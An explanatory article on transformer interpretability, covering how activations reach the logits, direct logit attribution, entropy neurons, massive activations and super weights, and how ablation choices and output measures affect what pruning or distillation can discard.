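# Which activations matter to a language model's outputs, and what pruning and distillation can safely discard

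## How do a model's internal activations become its output?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the values it computes from those weights and a particular text, so they change with the input. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which a stack of similar layers updates one vector (a list of numbers) per token.

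Researchers can often remove a large share of a model's activations with little visible change in its output. Some do this to find out which parts of the model produce an answer. Others want to leave out unneeded parts to make models cheaper to run, and they commonly try pruning or distillation. Pruning deletes weights or whole components from a trained model, aiming to save memory or computation while keeping the model's behaviour close to what it was. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a first, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and some methods also train it to match the teacher's internal activations.

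### From token to probabilities

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in the embedding, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. These vectors then pass through the model's layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use heavily because it is easy to study, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Gaperon, a newer model based on the Llama design, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

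Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block carries information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much to take from that position and from each earlier one, then combines transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. For example, a head can bring information from the position of "France" to the position of "is".

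The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) handles each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number between the nonlinear function and the second matrix is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, and it contributes that vector times its activation to the MLP's output.

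Both blocks add their results to the existing vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. They also showed that although software usually computes a layer's heads together, the result is the same as if each head separately added its own vector. Researchers say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream, meaning only that they take it as input and add to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components have no other channel across layers and positions.

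After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits, one score per vocabulary entry (50,257 in GPT-2). A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three entries, with logits of 3 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "London", the probabilities would be 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

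Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them out component by component. With e for the embedding, h for head outputs, m for MLP outputs, U for the unembedding and s for the divisor in the final normalisation, the formula is roughly

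logits = (U·e + U·h₁ + U·h₂ + … + U·m₁ + U·m₂ + …) / s

According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), interpretability work on finished transformers generally relies on this additive structure because it lets researchers examine each term alone. But s depends on the whole vector, so changing one term rescales all the others. The formula is exact for a single run, using the value s took in that run, but it does not predict what the logits would be if one term were missing.

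Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, gave its V4 models several parallel residual streams, with the update

X(next) = B·X + C·F(A·X)

Here A condenses the streams X into one input for the layer F, C spreads the layer's output back over the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. A component's output therefore passes through the B matrix of every later layer, and these matrices vary with the input. The Chinese company Moonshot uses "Attention Residuals" in its Kimi K3 model (Kimi, 2026). Each layer receives a mixture of earlier layers' outputs with softmax weights, which *Depth Memory* (2026) contrasts with the equal weights of the standard sum. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Results from GPT-2 or Llama may not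 hold for these newer designs.

### The routes from an activation to the output

The shortest route from an activation to the output is through the residual stream. A head or neuron at the last position adds a vector to the stream, and the unembedding turns that vector into logits with no later layer in between. This contribution is the component's direct effect, which researchers usually measure with direct logit attribution. Even a first-layer component has a direct effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) stresses that direct effects can skip many layers in models with residual streams.

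An activation can also change what later layers compute. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of two attention layers, each reduced to a single matrix, H₁ and H₂. For an input vector x, its output expands into four terms:

x·U + x·H₁·U + x·H₂·U + x·H₁·H₂·U

In the last term, the second layer takes the first layer's output as its input. That term can be large even when the first layer's direct effect, x·H₁·U, is close to zero. Each further layer would double the number of terms, and real layers are nonlinear, so nobody lists every path through a full-size model. Later layers can also remove what earlier layers added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this to clear space, by adding the negative of an earlier component's output.

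*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) separated these routes in GPT-2 Small, using the task of completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. It used path patching, which changes a head's output along chosen paths only. A few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect on the logit difference between the two names. The paper counts a path as direct even when it runs through later MLPs, as long as it avoids other heads, so it uses "direct" more broadly than the strict sense above.

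The model predicts the next token from the logits at the last position alone, so an activation at an earlier token such as "France" can affect the prediction only through attention at a later position. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same vector as both encoding the prediction at its own position and preparing information for later positions.

It is less clear how training produces activations that help with later predictions. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features for future use even when they are irrelevant to the present prediction. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help the present prediction also happen to help later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a linear predictor of later tokens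 on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2. Pre-cached features contributed less to this predictor than features with a direct use, which favours breadcrumbs for that ability. Under either explanation, a test that scores an activation only by the prediction at its own position misses its effect on later predictions.

### What researchers can remove

Removal can be very fine or very coarse. GPT-2 Small offers these choices:

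| Unit | What it includes | Number in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | One number in one matrix | About 124 million |
| Neuron | One middle value of an MLP, with its incoming and outgoing weights | 36,864 |
| Attention head | One head's matrices | 144 |
| Block | All the heads of a layer, or its whole MLP | 24 |
| Layer | One attention block and one MLP block | 12 |

Some units don't fit this scheme. A direction in the residual stream need not line up with any neuron, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses pieces of weight matrices as its units. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. Kimi K3, for example, runs 16 of its 896 experts per token.

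The choice of unit affects how much looks removable. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 for the smallest set of components that still performs a given task, considering components of several sizes at once. On the name-completion task, their method removed 73.6% of the neurons in the first of each MLP's two weight layers. The three earlier methods they compared, which work mainly on larger units or on connections between them, removed none. To remove a component, their method replaces its value with the one it takes on a slightly altered prompt, whereas ordinary pruning deletes the component permanently. Such replacement is one form of ablation, the general name for cutting out a component's contribution.

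### How far apart are two outputs?

To call a change small, one has to measure it. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution before removal, P, with the distribution after it, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a removal halves the three logits from the example, from 3, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities change from 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% to 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. The three terms of the sum are 0.249, −0.081 and −0.051, so the divergence is about 0.117. "Paris" is still the top answer, so an accuracy test would show no change.

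Swapping P and Q also changes the result, to 0.147 for the same pair. DeepSeek used the reversed order when it distilled several specialist teachers into the final V4 models.

Two reduced models can have similar accuracy even when one diverges much further from the full model. On the name-completion task, the reduced model of Haider and colleagues scored 95.8%, and one from an earlier method, Edge Pruning, scored 95.2%. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.466 for the first and 0.169 for the second.

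Peng and colleagues used the same measure on a 781-million-parameter model with four residual streams. They set two streams to zero, then restored one of them. On average over layers, restoring one stream removed between 58% and 84% of the divergence, depending on the pair. Much of what a single stream carries is evidently available from another, at least in this model.

### Three meanings of "no effect"

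Someone who says that a component has no effect on the output may be claiming any of the following:

- The component writes nothing directly to the logits.
- Removing it does not change the output on the inputs tested.
- Removing it would not change the output on any input.

Some neurons in the last layer influence the output even though they have almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero. A few "entropy neurons" have large output weights but write almost exclusively into these dimensions, so their direct effect is tiny. They still make the vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together, much as in the halving example.

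To check this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, where freezing the divisor in some cases left only a small fraction of the full change.

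Such neurons can also affect which answer the model gives. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) fixed 12 of them at their average values in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. Given the false statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then asked to complete the same sentence, the intact model answered "English" and the altered one "Japanese". Switches like this were rare. Among answers that had at first matched neither the prompt nor the model's stored knowledge, 2.5% changed to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3% when the researchers removed random neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some directions in these near-invisible dimensions shift the model's confidence considerably, while others do almost nothing when removed. A near-zero direct effect therefore doesn't show whether an activation matters.

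Tests on a set of inputs have a different weakness, which is that their results may not hold for other inputs. Haider and colleagues could remove 93.8% of GPT-2's heads for a task about which year a war ended, but only 76.4% for the name task. This left 9 heads for the year task and 34 for the name task, so at least 25 of the heads kept for the name task were removed for the year task. An idle expert in a mixture-of-experts model is an even clearer example, because it contributes nothing at a position where it does not run, but nobody would delete it for that reason.

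Testing cannot prove that removing a component never changes a model's output probabilities, because there are always more inputs to try. The proof has to come from the weights. For example, a neuron can be safely removed if its outgoing weights are all zero, as can a component that only ever adds the same amount to every logit. Elhage and colleagues similarly show that, leaving normalisation aside, one can rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and change all the numbers in the stream without changing the model's behaviour.

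People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. They measure a small direct effect and conclude that the component is unimportant, or they see a steady test score and conclude that the deleted part was redundant. Haider and colleagues describe many neurons as "in fact, unnecessary", which is fair in context because they tie the phrase to task performance and distinguish their search from pruning for deployment. Out of context, it would suggest that the neurons can be safely deleted. Three tasks are weak evidence for that, because a pruned model has to run without the deleted parts on every text it later processes.

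## How much does each component write directly into the logits?

Direct logit attribution measures each component's term in the sum that makes up a logit. It takes little compute because it needs only one ordinary run of the model, with nothing removed. But it assigns zero or near-zero contributions to some components whose removal ruins the model.

### Splitting a logit difference

The unembedding holds one vector per vocabulary entry. A token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised residual stream: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. To compare two tokens, subtract one unembedding vector from the other and call the result w. If the components write c₁, c₂ and so on, and s is the divisor in the final normalisation, then

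logit difference = (w·c₁ + w·c₂ + w·c₃ + …) / s

Each term, divided by s, is one component's share. A positive share favours the first token, and a negative share favours the second. In most recent models, s is the root mean square of the vector's entries. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives this formula, with w including the fixed factor by which the normalisation multiplies each entry. GPT-2's older normalisation also subtracts the average of the entries, but that step is linear, so the sum still splits into one share per component.

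A component that adds the same constant to every logit would have a large share of each one but no influence on the output. Researchers who study a single token therefore subtract the average over the vocabulary first. *Every Component Is a Lookup* notes that the difference between two logits needs no such correction, because the constant cancels. However, a component that raises both tokens' logits equally gets a share of zero, even if it lifts both far above the rest of the vocabulary.

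An invented model with only three numbers in its residual stream shows how the shares behave. Let w be (1, 1, 0).

| Component | Writes | w·c | Share (w·c / s) | Fall in the difference if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Head 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Head 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Neuron | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |

The four vectors add up to (2, 1, 4). Its root mean square is √7, or about 2.65, and its dot product with w is 3, so the logit difference is 1.13. Without the neuron, the vector is (2, 1, 1), the root mean square falls to 1.41 and the difference rises to 2.12. The neuron has no direct share in the logit difference but nearly halves it by raising the root mean square, which makes the favoured token 3.1 times as likely as its rival instead of 8.3 times.

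Only head 1 has the same number in the last two columns. The shares add up to the full 1.13, while the removal effects add up to about 0.01, so the shares describe this run well but are poor predictors of what happens when a component is removed.

Splitting logits into component shares works well in real models. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the fixed divisor as an approximation that makes the shares additive and approximately recovers the correct token's logit. In a worked example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the shares add up to 0.04 logits more than the exact difference of 4.31.

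The forecasting works much less well. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, using GPT-2 Small and 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalisation and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's share. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true change (confidence interval 30% to 66%), compared with 59% for the invented model. The gap was zero in a version of GPT-2 Small that they fine-tuned so that every normalisation divides by a fixed number. The test alters only the final vector, so later layers don't contribute to the error, which comes entirely from the divisor.

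Papers differ on whether a component's direct effect includes the change it causes in the divisor. Baroni and colleagues include that change, whereas Stolfo and colleagues hold the divisor fixed and count any effect through it as indirect. Here, "share" always means the value with the divisor fixed.

### The same reading at earlier layers

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream before the last layer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as pausing the computation early and converting the stream into a probability distribution at each layer. Researchers use it to find the layer at which an answer becomes the top prediction. Direct logit attribution applies the same method to each component's output instead of the accumulated stream. A head's output is a weighted sum over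 the tokens it attends to, so *Summing Up the Facts* also splits a head's contribution by source token. *Sparse Readout Prism* splits each layer's contribution by learned features, which are directions in the stream.

The change in the lens from one layer to the next can differ from that layer's contribution, even in sign, because the lens's divisor changes with the vector's length. If the invented model's components write in the order of the table, the lens gives 1.22, then 2.09, 2.12 and finally 1.13. Head 2 has a negative share, yet the reading rises slightly when it writes, because it shortens the vector. If the final divisor were used throughout, the readings would be 0.38, 1.51, 1.13 and 1.13, and the steps between them would match the shares.

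A low reading at an early layer is also ambiguous. The residual stream may not contain the answer, or it may contain the answer in directions that have little effect on the logits until a later layer converts them.

### Heads that raise and lower the right name

The best-known use of these shares is on indirect object identification, the name-completion task from *Interpretability in the Wild*. The logit difference in this task is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

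Among the late heads with a large direct effect in GPT-2 Small, "name movers" attend to the right name and copy it into the logits, which gives them positive shares, while "negative name movers" attend to the same name and lower its logit. Heads in somewhat earlier layers, which the 2022 paper called S-inhibition heads, act indirectly by steering the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. A list of shares attributes the result to the name movers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* makes the general point that direct accounting attributes an effect to the last component to write something, even when the information came from elsewhere.

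Haider and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.2-1B, a newer Meta model with 16 layers of 32 heads. Their pruning method kept 58 of the 512 heads, mostly in layers 8 to 11 and 14 to 15, counting from zero. Of the heads it kept, heads 15 and 31 in layer 14 and heads 12 and 20 in layer 15 had clearly positive shares and attended to the right name. Heads 6, 8 and 13 in layer 15 had negative shares. The researchers suggest that some heads with negative shares may keep the model from becoming overconfident, though this can't be determined from the shares alone.

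The signs in that paper are more reliable than the role names. It calls head 8 an "S-inhibitor", a head that suppresses the repeated name. But lowering the wrong name's logit raises the logit difference, so a head that did only this would have a positive share. The paper also gives two accounts of which name heads 6 and 13 attend to. It lists shares only for heads that survived pruning, so we can't tell from it how much the other 454 heads write. The broad pattern from GPT-2 does carry over, with late heads writing in both directions.

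Based on the shares alone, pruning the heads with negative shares should improve the model on this one measure. Whether it does depends on how the remaining heads respond.

Direct contributions to the logits can be spread across many heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studied prompts from which a model has to infer the right label. In a Qwen model, 14 heads carried half of the direct change in the margin between two labels, and 46 carried 80%. In SmolLM3, the numbers were 8 and 45. The final MLPs wrote in the opposite direction, towards whichever label had appeared most often. Keeping only the heads with the largest shares would discard many small contributions that together make up a good part of the direct change.

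### Neurons that act through the divisor

Entropy neurons in the last layer are real counterparts of the neuron in the invented example. They lengthen the final vector without favouring any token. Stolfo and colleagues found them by searching for last-layer neurons with large output weights and an almost uniform effect on all logits. They reasoned that training penalises large weights, so these weights would probably have shrunk if they did nothing. They found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

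To see what neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small does, researchers gave the model 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by the same 100 tokens again. Models predict the second copy with high confidence because induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When the researchers capped the neuron during the second copy at its average value from the first, the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell by up to 70%. So the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence on repeated text. Its activation dropped considerably when the researchers forced one induction head to attend only to the first token, so its behaviour depends on that head.

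On ordinary web text, the neuron slightly worsens predictions that are already correct and reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. In one example, the model predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron was active just before this error. Pruning the neuron would hardly change which token ranks first, so an accuracy test could easily miss the harm.

The models without a variable divisor provide an independent check. Baroni and colleagues fixed each of three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at its average activation. This raised the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token) in the original model but did not change it in the version with fixed divisors. That version was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 against 2.86, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Fine-tuning explains part of the drop in the neurons'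 effect, because they had already lost much of it in a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning and ordinary normalisation. The researchers also suspect that the overconfidence has other causes besides the disabled entropy neurons.

A related group, token frequency neurons, does write to the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. They therefore contribute clearly to the logit difference between a common word and a rare one, but almost nothing to the difference between two equally common names, so a researcher who looked only at the name task would overlook them.

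### Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

Entropy neurons use a part of the residual stream that has almost no influence on the logits. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) asked whether that part also matters to earlier layers. Cancedda used singular value decomposition to rank the stream's directions by how strongly the unembedding responds to them, then divided the 5,120 directions in LLaMA2 13B into 20 bands of 256 and called the weakest band "dark". Some MLPs and heads had weights well suited to writing to this band. One possible explanation was that these components are useless and training had moved their output to where it does no harm.

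When Cancedda filtered the output of the MLP in layer 3 (counting from zero), the loss stayed high until the filter let through the last 5% of directions, the dark band. These 256 directions are the least important by direct logit attribution, but they carry most of what this MLP contributes.

Signals in the dark band serve attention sinks. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so it must attend to something even when no token has useful information for it. In trained models, many heads then attend mostly to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In LLaMA2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector at the first position, almost entirely in the dark band. The vector stays in the residual stream and draws attention from later tokens until the last few layers erase it.

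Cancedda confirmed this by adding the filtered part of one text's stream to another text's stream at the same position, instead of deleting it. Every text starts with the same marker, so the swap changed every position except the first. Performance no longer dropped sharply when he altered the dark band this way, but it did when he filtered only the first position.

When Cancedda kept the dark band but removed the five bands next to it (a quarter of all directions) after layer 12, the average loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74. He describes this as low, and it is compared with the other filters, but perplexity (the exponential of the average loss; lower is better) rose by about 31%. The model still wrote coherent text with 10 to 20% of directions removed and the sink preserved, but a filter that removed about 10% and broke the sink made it produce strings of repeated letters and numbers. The main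 tests used 405 English prompts, and repetitions with code and with the 7B and 70B models gave similar results.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Most of the length of the vector at the first position comes from a few very large values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's stream. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. These values appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions. In LLaMA2-13B they first appeared in the fourth layer, the same one Cancedda identified as layer 3, counting from zero.

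Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed these values once, in the layer where they first appear:

| Model and change | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, massive activations set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
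| LLaMA2-13B, set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the massive activations to zero (zero ablation) stops the model from working because later layers rely on them, whereas setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages (mean ablation) has almost no effect, because they barely vary with the text and so carry hardly any information about the particular input.

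Direct logit attribution misses massive activations because they occur at the first token or at a punctuation mark, while the prediction is computed from the residual stream at the last position. Unless the last token has a massive activation, their direct contribution to the logits is exactly zero, and they can affect the output only through attention. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after the activations appear. Attention to those tokens adds nearly the same value at every later token, so it acts like a constant added to the heads' output.

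Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the values arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction. An early MLP then multiplies two projections of that vector, and its output for vectors near this direction grows with the square of their alignment. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they examined, over 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first. One or more blocks near the end cancel these activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

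Before the next attention block, normalisation divides the whole vector by a number that depends mostly on the massive values, so the token's other entries shrink to almost nothing. The normalised vectors of different sink tokens are therefore nearly identical, and attention heads can learn to match that one fixed pattern.

Other recent work also finds that the jump originates early, but differs on what triggers it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces it to one layer's normalisation and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single entry in the MLP's input controls it, and reports that an assumption behind an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. In models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026)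 finds sinks on the usual tokens, such as the first token, punctuation, and function words like "the" and "of".

How much a model depends on these values varies far more than the LLaMA2 results suggested. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models, this time with the special start marker that most models expect. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

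| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse. Models in which the values jump up early, stay flat and drop sharply near the end tended to degrade more, but Gemma-7B was an exception. So even an activation thousands of times larger than its neighbours may be nearly dispensable, and finding out requires testing each model.

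Training can also avoid massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens with different kinds of normalisation. The standard design reached a perplexity of 10.1, and its largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalisation after each block lowered the perplexity to 9.8 and the largest activation to 520. Another variant had a perplexity of 10.0 and a largest activation of 92. Yet attention sinks remained about as common, at 42 to 45% by the paper's measure, compared with 46% in the standard model. Baroni and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed the variable divisor from GPT-2. The first token's vector, which had been several times longer than the others, shrank to an ordinary length, but the share of heads using it as a sink fell only from 55% to 45%.

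So neither attention sinks nor language models need massive activations, but a trained model's attention may have come to depend on them. This is a reason to treat pruning and retraining differently, because a student model trained from scratch could do without values that we can't simply zero out in its teacher.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single weight out of billions could, in some models, raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple's post *The "Super Weight"* shows Llama-7B producing gibberish after such a deletion.

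Removing the weight damages the model through its effect on the massive activations. The weight sits in the last matrix of an MLP, which writes the block's output to the residual stream, and Yu and colleagues identified it as a source of these activations. This fits a later finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that the matrix has unusually large entries in exactly the blocks that create or cancel massive activations. Because the weight acts mainly at sink tokens, the shares at the last position don't reflect its importance.

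Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) retested the claim on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. In five of them, they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and all five collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell to 27%, where guessing gives about 25%. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, down from 73.3%, so choosing among four fixed answers evidently requires much less of a model than writing text does.

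In the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights instead and measured no effect, which shows that a very large weight can be harmless. They also conclude that super weights are not universal. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because they chose these weights by size alone and did not trace which ones produce the massive activations. Owen and colleagues studied two of the same models, Llama 3.2-1B and 3B, and found that zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity into the thousands. It seems quite possible that both models have critical weights that a search by size missed.

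Where super weights exist, they do not seem to depend on the text. Across 1,000 samples from WikiText, the same nine positions in OLMo-1B always produced the largest activation spikes. Mixture-of-experts models have an equivalent at the level of whole experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text.

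A model can recover from the loss of a super weight without getting the weight back. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, deleted the super weight in OLMo-1B and then trained a small correction to a single row of a weight matrix. The correction restored about 93% of the lost performance, compensating for the missing weight without reproducing its value.

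## What happens to the output when a component is removed?

Since shares are poor forecasts of what a model would do without a component, the obvious alternative is to run it again with the component removed. The component's total effect is the change this causes in a chosen measure of the output. If Y(x) is the measure on input x, and Y(x; c = v) is its value when a replacement v stands in for the output of component c, then

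total effect = Y(x; c = v) − Y(x)

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition with the logit of the model's top answer as Y. Unlike a share, the total effect includes every change in later layers. But it depends on the replacement, the inputs and the measure, so changing any of these can change which components look important.

### What goes in the component's place

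Leaving a component out amounts to adding a vector of zeros to the residual stream, and zeros are only one possible replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main options:

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | How does the model do if we delete the part and change nothing else? |
| Mean | Its average over a set of inputs | How much depends on the way the output varies between inputs? |
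| Resample | Its output on another input, picked at random | What happens if the part supplies information about the wrong text? |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input with one relevant detail changed | How much depends on that detail? |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How well could the model do with no information from the part? |

Zero ablation is closest to ordinary pruning. Mean ablation can also be used in practice, because a pruned model can add a fixed vector in place of the removed component with almost no overhead. The choice between them can determine whether the model still works. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero broke the model, but setting them to their average values did no harm.

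Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input, and only this damage shows what the component contributed. "Spoofing" adds false information. If a head normally supplies the name "Mary", resample ablation may supply "Peter" from an unrelated sentence, and later layers then work with a wrong name instead of no name. The replacement may also clash with what the other components supply, which puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

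Zero can also be an extreme value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement on a scale defined by a pair of opposite inputs. If a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false version of it, the neutral value is the midpoint, 3. Setting the neuron to zero moves it three times as far from neutral as the false statement does, in the same direction, so later layers get a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. Mean ablation gives a value near the midpoint on average, though not for every pair, and resample ablation uses whatever value the neuron has on the other input.

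Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by replacing a component's output with the least harmful constant. Li and Janson find this constant by starting from the component's average and adjusting it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average over constants. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

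On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, that extra damage was most of what the older methods measured. For the median head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. The ranking of the components also depended on the method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which they used as a reference because it disturbs the model little. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

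Optimal ablation is also limited, because its constant is fitted to a particular task. A constant that works for sentences about two people and a gift may work badly for computer code.

### How the measure changes the ranking

The earlier example gave "Paris" a logit of 3, "Lyon" 1 and "London" 0. Suppose that removing any one of three components changes these logits as follows:

| Removed | New logits | Change in the logit difference, "Paris" minus "Lyon" | Change in loss if "Paris" is correct | KL divergence |
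|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 2 | 0 | +0.24 | 0.154 |
| B | 3, 0, 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.072 |
| C | 2, 1, 0 | −1 | +0.24 | 0.082 |

Component A has no effect on the logit difference but the largest effect on the KL divergence, because removing it only raises the logit for "London", which the logit difference does not include. Component B has no effect on the loss, because removing it only swaps the probabilities of the two wrong answers.

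Results from GPT-2 Small show a similar reversal. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed various sets of eight heads and compared each result with a reference removal. A set chosen by a gradient-based score missed the reference logit difference by 2.70, while a set from further down the paper's own ranking missed it by 2.03. By KL divergence, the gradient-based set was closer to the reference, at 1.02 compared with 1.38.

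Researchers disagree about how best to measure the effect of removing a component. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that some prefer KL divergence because it covers the whole vocabulary, while others prefer task accuracy because KL divergence gives weight to words irrelevant to the task. Their paper reports both measures. The logit difference seems the natural choice for studying how a model chooses between two names, but someone who wants to delete the component permanently has more reason to care about the rest of the vocabulary.

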